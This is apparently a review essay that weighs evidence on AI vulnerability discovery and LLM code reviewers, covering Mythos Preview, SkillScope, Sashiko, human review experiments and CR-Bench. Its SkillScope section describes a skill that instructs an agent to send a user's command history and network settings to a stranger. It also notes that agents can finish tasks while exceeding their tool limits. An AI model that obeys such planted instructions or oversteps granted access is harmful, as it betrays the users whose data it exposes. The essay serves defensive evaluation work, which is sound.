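*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known AI discoveries of operating-system flaws. The paper comes from Anthropic, which developed the model. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had produced nearly a dozen working attacks, each combining two to four flaws, that turned an ordinary Linux user into an administrator. It also found escalation flaws in most other major operating systems. However, in several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, it did not produce a working attack that could be launched from another machine.

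These counts of discoveries do not give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many flaws of this kind the Linux kernel contains. Finding 25 would be a recall of 50% if there were 50, but only 1% if there were 2,500. Carlini and colleagues looked for unknown flaws to rule out memorisation, so they have no list to measure recall against. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) described the evidence in the announcement as "a barrage of hair-raising anecdotes".

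The assessment doesn't give an overall false discovery rate either. Professional reviewers checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. But Anthropic had already screened the reports and sent the reviewers the most severe, so the result is weak evidence about the thousands of others.

One comparison does show progress between models. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview once each on about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects, and Mythos Preview caused at least twice as many crashes.

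Other tests start with a known flaw and measure whether the model can exploit it. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), Mythos crashed the system with 18 of 21 known kernel bugs and built eight working exploits. In Anthropic's own test, the model picked 40 of 100 known Linux flaws as promising and wrote successful escalation attacks for more than half of the 40. These results matter for deciding how quickly to install updates, but they do not measure how well a reviewer finds flaws, because the researchers supplied the flaws.

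Memory errors are also unusually easy to confirm. A tester can run the program with a tool that detects invalid memory access, and this check is so reliable that all 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 found and Anthropic sent to Firefox proved real. Carlini and colleagues say they have no comparable check for logic flaws, where the code does something its security rules forbid. A missing permission check is a logic flaw, so the near-perfect precision on memory errors does not extend to it.

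Even a confirmed crash may not reveal how serious a kernel flaw is. In *SoK: From Crash to Patch*, Bai, She and colleagues studied 6,946 fixed kernel bugs from the automated tester syzbot. About a quarter of the original reports described a seemingly harmless problem, such as a warning or a hang. In 10.8% of those cases, the eventual fix changed code relevant to memory safety. The researchers also conclude that kernel developers now receive bug reports faster than they can handle them.

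### Access that works as written

The flaws that Mythos found are mistakes, as are most defects in the benchmarks used to test LLM reviewers. But a component that gathers access may contain no mistakes. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill called "deep-work" that records working sessions and charts them. When a user requests the chart for the past week, the skill also instructs the agent to send the report, network settings and the user's command history to a stranger on Telegram. Each step runs as its author wrote it, so a reviewer can object only by asking whether the user's request justifies that step.

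Wu and colleagues turn that question into a test. An action a is excessive for a request p if

the request does not authorise a, or the task can be completed without a

Whether an action passes depends on the user's request. For example, a skill that analyses a code repository may upload its report if the user wants it shared, but not if the user wants a local summary.

Their system, SkillScope, maps the steps in a skill's instructions and scripts and picks out suspicious ones. It then writes requests that should trigger those steps and runs the skill twice for each request, once normally and once with the suspicious step disabled. GPT-5.1 judges whether the request authorised the step and whether the second run still completed the task. Wu and colleagues tested it on 200 hand-labelled skills, half of which took excessive actions:

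| Reviewer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| SkillScope, GPT-5.1 | 94.1% | 95.0% |
| SkillScope without the two runs | 76.6% | 82.0% |
| SkillScope with the model reading raw files instead of the map | 74.5% | 73.0% |
| Cisco's Skill Scanner | 75.7% | 81.0% |
| Skill-Sec-Scan, rules only | 54.9% | 45.0% |

Skill-Sec-Scan did little better than chance, since labelling skills at random would give a precision of 50%. But it and Cisco's scanner look for signs of malice or danger, so this comparison favours SkillScope. A fairer comparison is with versions of SkillScope that have one part replaced, which suggests that the map and the two runs both help considerably, even with the same model.

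SkillScope reported excessive actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills (9.6%) on public marketplaces. Wu and colleagues checked 300 of these reports by hand and estimate that 94% of all the reports are correct. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the earlier test, in which SkillScope wrongly flagged 6 of 100 sound skills. At that rate, about 4,000 of the 6,590 reports would be false, and even a 3% rate would mean about 2,000. The sound skills in the test may have been harder to judge than most. The people checking the reports also saw SkillScope's explanation for each one, which may have made them too ready to agree with it.

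In 77% of the reported skills, the excessive actions came only from the written instructions, so a reviewer that reads just the scripts would miss them.

Some requests justify actions that would otherwise be excessive, so removing all such actions blocks legitimate work. When Wu and colleagues removed them all, the agent could complete only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks. When they instead made each action conditional on the user's request, the agent completed all 249, and excessive actions fell from 472 to 54.

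A scanner that ignores purpose can also wrongly flag legitimate security tools, which often have to read credentials or search for sensitive files. SkillScan flagged 67% of the security-testing skills in Liu and colleagues' sample. The researchers reviewed 60 of the flagged skills and found that 68% behaved like legitimate tools.

Judging access by purpose also depends on an honest statement of that purpose. SkillScope uses a skill's description to decide which actions look suspicious, so an author could make more access seem normal by describing the skill broadly. SkillScope can also miss behaviour that leaves no trace in the files and does not occur during the test runs. Scoring an agent on whether it finishes its task won't reveal excessive access either. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* that an agent can succeed without respecting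 the limits on its tools.

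## LLM reviewers compared and combined with human reviewers

Teams that adopt an LLM reviewer usually have people reviewing the code already, so they need to know what the tool finds that those people miss and whether its comments change how they review. Most of the evidence on both questions covers bugs in general, not resource leaks or access control.

### Sashiko's test on bugs that people missed

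When Linux developers fix a bug, they usually add a "Fixes:" tag naming the earlier commit that caused it. To test whether the Linux Foundation's *Sashiko* could find such bugs, its developers used the last 1,000 commits with these tags, unfiltered. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the tool found 53.6% of the bugs, according to its README. The margin of sampling error is about three percentage points either way.

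All of these bugs had passed human review, but this does not mean that human reviewers have a recall of zero. Suppose they catch a share H of the bugs in submitted patches and Sashiko finds 53.6% of the rest. Together they catch

H + 0.536 × (1 − H)

If human reviewers catch 50% of bugs, adding Sashiko raises the combined recall to about 77%, and if they catch 90%, to about 95%. Sashiko scores 53.6% in both cases because the sample contains only bugs that human reviewers missed. The test therefore estimates what Sashiko adds to human review, provided that people keep reviewing as carefully as before.

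The sample also leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet. Gushchin says recall was in the low 30s a couple of months before the launch and rose with better models and prompts. If the developers adjusted the prompts using the same 1,000 bugs, recall on new patches is probably somewhat lower. Gushchin also thinks 100% recall is out of reach because some bugs, including performance problems, are very hard or impossible to see in the code. That fits ShadowProbe's results, in which a model missed most slow functions until it could time them.

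Sashiko's developers give no separate figures for leaks or access control. One of the tool's 11 stages looks for memory leaks and object lifetime errors. The security stage covers buffer overflows, race conditions and leaked information, some of which can lead to privilege escalation. Its description does not mention missing permission checks. Sashiko may therefore do much better on leaks than on authorization.

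### False alarms per review and per comment

According to the README, the false-positive rate is "well within 20% range", based on limited manual checks, and most false positives are in a gray zone. In May 2026, LWN reported a later rate of about 10% across 1,500 email threads. Gushchin has asked for a set of commits that experts have certified as sound, so that the rate can be measured properly.

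A false-alarm rate per comment can differ greatly from one per review or email thread, as the dispute between Morton and Stoakes showed. The 204 reviews in *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* contained 466 findings, or about 2.3 each. If each review had two independent comments, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, 19% of reviews would contain a false alarm but only 1% would be entirely wrong, so someone could reasonably report the tool's false-alarm rate as 1%, 10% or 19%.

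Some maintainers have judged Sashiko's false-alarm rate acceptable after trying it. A developer of ext4, a Linux file system, reported that the ext4 developers first had its reviews sent only to patch authors and the maintainer. They found few enough false alarms that they decided to have the reviews copied to their whole mailing list. On LWN, the developer pbonzini wrote that most developers they had spoken to also found the rate acceptable, and that human reviewers raise false alarms too, but "we just call them questions". These are opinions of people who chose to use the tool, and neither account includes a count of human reviewers' false alarms.

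An average also hides differences between kinds of comment. About 12% of the findings in *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* concerned how a patch interacts with existing code. These comments average 103 words and take the longest to read, but they may also be the hardest for a human reviewer to produce. A project that simply asked for shorter reviews could lose some of the comments it most needs.

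### A review of two storage projects

The developers of libblockdev and UDisks, two Linux storage projects, used Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 to review code that people had already reviewed. Together, the projects contain about 100,000 lines of C. The model reported 235 issues, 110 in libblockdev and 125 in UDisks. The largest group was 41 resource-handling issues, mostly memory leaks. Most of the leaks, like the one in `read_header`, were on error paths, which ordinary tests seldom reach.

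The developers checked each issue before fixing it and fixed more than 200. If the 235 include every report the model made, at least 85% were real. But the developers say that false and trivial reports seemed to outnumber new real ones in the later runs, so they may have left some false reports out of the total. They don't say how many of the 41 resource issues were real. They had no list of known leaks, so recall is unknown.

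One run was not enough, because the model seemed to stop after a certain number of issues. Once the developers had fixed those, the model reported new ones in response to the same prompt. They repeated this until a run found almost no real issues. Limiting the model to one module or file gave slightly better results within it, but also more false reports, because the model missed connections to the rest of the project.

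They also tested the model on two access flaws that people had reported in February. UDisks runs with full administrator rights, so it must check whether an ordinary user may perform each operation. Two functions, which back up and restore the header of an encrypted disk, lacked this check. Two developers had reviewed this code and missed the flaw.

The model also missed the missing authorization check in its first two runs, when the prompt asked only for a code review. In a third run, the developers asked it to focus on security. It then reported both functions and cited five other handlers in the same file that, unlike these two, called the authorization function. This is only one example, and the developers already knew what they hoped to find. But it shows that an instruction to focus on security can determine whether a model detects a missing check, and the same is true of people.

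### What human reviewers find without AI

In *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), 150 people, most of them software engineers, reviewed a code change online. Its two vulnerabilities were an error message that exposed sensitive data and the use of MD5, an outdated algorithm, to protect passwords. Some participants had no special instructions, while the others were asked to look for security problems, some of them with a checklist.

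| Instructions | Participants | Found the exposed data | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a checklist for this change | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Telling participants to think about security made them much more likely to find vulnerabilities, and the checklists added little or nothing. Braz and colleagues describe participants with security instructions as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio. The chance of finding the MD5 flaw roughly tripled. Participants without security instructions who missed the exposed data most often said they had been concentrating on something else. One who missed the MD5 flaw assumed there would be a separate security assessment.

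Reviewers also find a flaw more easily when it follows a familiar pattern. In an earlier experiment with 146 participants, described in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues compared two flaws in a program for managing employees' holidays. One allowed SQL injection, a textbook attack in which a user's input alters a database query. The other let an employee buy a negative number of holiday days and receive money instead of paying. Of the 80 people who reviewed the first flaw, 52 (65%) found it, compared with 14 of the 66 (21%) who reviewed the second.

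The second flaw is closer to a missing authorization check, because the code looks safe unless the reviewer considers what the application should allow. A general warning was often not enough to help people find the flaws in the experiment. Of the 80 people who missed the flaw they were given, 60 still had not found it after the researchers told them that the change contained a vulnerability.

In a separate experiment from 2013, 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found all seven. Braz and colleagues cite this as evidence that manual review is not very effective. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so human reviewers also face a trade-off between recall and false alarms.

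None of these experiments tested leaks or missing ownership checks, and no LLM reviewed the same code. The 46% here therefore can't fairly be compared with the 80% of C and C++ leaks that Claude Code found in Li and colleagues' test. The participants' search was easier because they had only a short change to read, but Claude Code's prompt named the exact type of weakness. A fair comparison would give people and models the same code, the same instructions and a similar amount of time, and would count false alarms for both.

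In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues planted 48 problems in small Java and Python programs of 75 to 528 lines. Professional developers working without AI found a median of 50% of the problems in each program, while GPT-4 found an average of 42%. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and about three-quarters of the problems concerned matters such as documentation and structure, so the results are weak evidence of how a current model would compare with developers on security flaws.

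### How AI comments change a human review

That experiment mainly tested how people use an AI review. Twenty-nine developers completed 72 reviews, 24 under each of three conditions. They had no AI review in the first, started from a GPT-4 review in the second, and started from a review that identified every planted problem in the third. The researchers wrote the third condition's reviews themselves but told the participants that they came from an AI.

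| Result | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Review with every planted problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems found, median | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Mean time per review | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Median time per review | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |

The median share of planted problems that developers found stayed at 50% when they had GPT-4's review. They kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised, but they concentrated on the lines it had pointed to and found few of the other problems. GPT-4 supplied about 42% of the problems, so if the developers had searched as thoroughly as they did without it and found half of the remaining 58%, the total would have been about 71%. That figure is only a rough expectation, because people and models may tend to miss the same difficult problems.

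Sashiko found 53.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, but it adds that much to human review only if people keep searching as carefully as before. If they search less carefully because the tool has already reviewed the code, some bugs they would have caught will get through.

Tufano and colleagues' experiment was too small to rule out a substantial benefit or harm from GPT-4's reviews. In their statistical model, the reviews made almost no difference to the odds of finding a given problem, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about half the odds to about twice the odds. The differences in time could also be due to chance. There was no sign that the AI reviews saved time, even when they identified every planted problem, because developers still had to read and check the comments.

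One of the planted problems resembles the string example in `strip_markers`. The researchers replaced an efficient way of building text in Java with repeated string concatenation, which copies the text again at each step. They do not report separately how many people found this problem. There is similarly little evidence elsewhere on whether AI comments help people notice code that wastes resources.

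Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers inspect the code themselves before reading the AI's comments. This should preserve the reviewer's own search, although the experiment did not test it. Some developers prefer the opposite order. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), researchers tried two versions of an LLM assistant at the Swedish company WirelessCar, one that gave its review at the start and one that answered questions on request. Developers generally preferred the first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference does not show that they found more defects with it.

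People may also behave differently when their own project is at stake. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) notes that participants in a controlled experiment do not own the code and face no consequences for accepting bad advice. Developers who would have to deal with the resulting bug might check the AI's comments more carefully and search more widely.

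Any effect on people's reviewing skills would take longer to appear. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), an analysis of practitioners' writing, describes a possible cycle in which large amounts of AI-written code lead to shallower reviews, which leave people less able to review that code later. Practitioners also suggest that AI assistance could improve reviewers' skills, and they disagree about whether full automation would make code more or less secure. These are all hypotheses based on opinion rather than measurement.

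### How often developers act on AI comments

At OpenAI, an LLM reviewer built on models from the GPT-5-Codex family checks every proposed code change, and authors change their code in response to 52.7% of its comments (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*). The share was 53% for code that people wrote and 46% for code that Codex wrote without human help.

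The 52.7% measures how often authors act on comments, not how often the comments are correct. An author may ignore a correct comment because the problem is too minor to fix, or change sound code because a wrong comment sounds convincing. Authors also often use Codex to make the change, so acting on a comment takes little effort. Still, the figure shows that developers consider about half the comments worth some action. OpenAI, which sells the reviewer, gives no separate figures for leaks or access control.

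Trębacz and colleagues deliberately gave up some recall to reduce false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They want each comment to have a positive expected value. If P is the probability that the comment is correct, S the cost that a correct comment saves, V the cost of checking it and F the additional cost of a false alarm, the expected value is

P × S − V − (1 − P) × F

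This is positive when

P > (V + F) / (S + F)

Suppose a comment takes ten minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another five. If a correct comment prevents a bug that would take three hours to fix later, the comment is worth making when its chance of being correct is above about 8%. If it would save only 20 minutes, that chance has to be above 60%. A reviewer should therefore report a possible account takeover on much weaker evidence than a minor inefficiency. A single precision target for all comments would either exclude serious suspicions or let through too many trivial ones.

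Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found in *CR-Bench* that pushing a model to find more bugs can quickly increase the number of bad comments. They tested two models on 174 pull requests (proposed code changes) that each introduced a known bug. The models reviewed each change either in one pass or in a loop that prompted them to look for bugs they had missed. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then sorted the comments into those that found the known bug, other valid suggestions and noise.

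| Model and method | Known bugs found | Comments per change | Comments judged useful | Noise comments per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one pass | 27% | 7.6 | 84% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.2, loop | 33% | 6.4 | 66% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, one pass | 18% | 5.2 | 74% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5-mini, loop | 28% | 8.6 | 48% | 4.5 |

The comment counts are calculated from the published recall and precision. With GPT-5.2, the loop found ten more bugs across the 174 changes but added about 160 noise comments, or 16 for each extra bug. That might be acceptable in a security audit but would be tiresome in everyday review.

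A comment counts as "useful" here if Claude Sonnet 4.5 considered it valid, and no developer had to decide whether to act on it. The share of useful comments, 84%, is much higher than the 52.7% of comments that led to a change at OpenAI. The figures come from different models and code, but part of the gap may come from valid comments that are not worth acting on.

Neither model found any of the memory bugs in *CR-Bench*. Pereira and colleagues consider this unsurprising because such bugs usually show up when a program runs. However, coding agents found most of the known leaks in Li and colleagues' test by reading the code. *CR-Bench* is built on Python projects such as Django, and 80% of its verified bugs are structural mistakes. It can therefore have contained only a few memory bugs, and missing them is weak evidence of how well the models detect leaks in C.

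### Whether several models find more than one

If different models miss different defects, a team could raise recall by using more than one. *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer* (Stone, 2026) examined 18 reviews at one software team. Two to four models reviewed each piece of code independently, and a person, with help from Claude, decided which of their findings were real. This produced 154 confirmed issues. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest recall, at 64% of 28 issues, while GPT-5.5 found 59.5% of a larger set of 111. Of the 154 issues, 87 (56.5%) were found by only one model.

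Stone also reports that models from one provider covered an average of 33.6% of the issues, and models from two providers covered 57.1%. This exaggerates the benefit of a second provider, because only OpenAI's models reviewed all the code that contained confirmed issues. When another provider comes first, some of the increase can come from code that its models did not review. Coverage reaches 100% with all five providers only because the list of confirmed issues consists almost entirely of issues the models found.

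Comparing pairs of models that reviewed the same code is fairer. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 together found 76 issues in the code they both reviewed, and both models found 27 of these. Each model therefore found an average of (76 + 27) / 2 = 51.5 issues, so the two together found about 48% more than one model did on average. For the median pair of models, the increase was about 46%.

A second run of the same model might have helped nearly as much. When Paina and colleagues tested whole projects, about 43% of the findings in one run of GPT-5.6 Luna did not appear in another. That figure covers a different task and is not limited to confirmed bugs, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable. But Stone never ran a model twice on identical code, and so cannot tell how much of the gain came from using a different model and how much from reviewing the code again. A team could separate these effects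 by comparing two runs of one model with one run each of two models.

The gain from combining reviewers also depends on the kind of defect. In Semgrep's test on 27 authorization flaws, combining five models helped little because they mostly missed the same flaws.

Adding more models is especially unlikely to help when the code doesn't contain the information needed to recognise a defect. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes experiments with bugs planted in five Python functions. One function, which estimates a rate between known values, used the wrong method for its field, but nothing in the code indicated which method was right. In each of five reviews, Claude raised a separate concern about whether the input was sorted and declared the implementation correct. If the convention were written down, a reviewer, whether a person or a model, could check the code against it. The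 same applies to an ownership policy that exists only in a developer's head.
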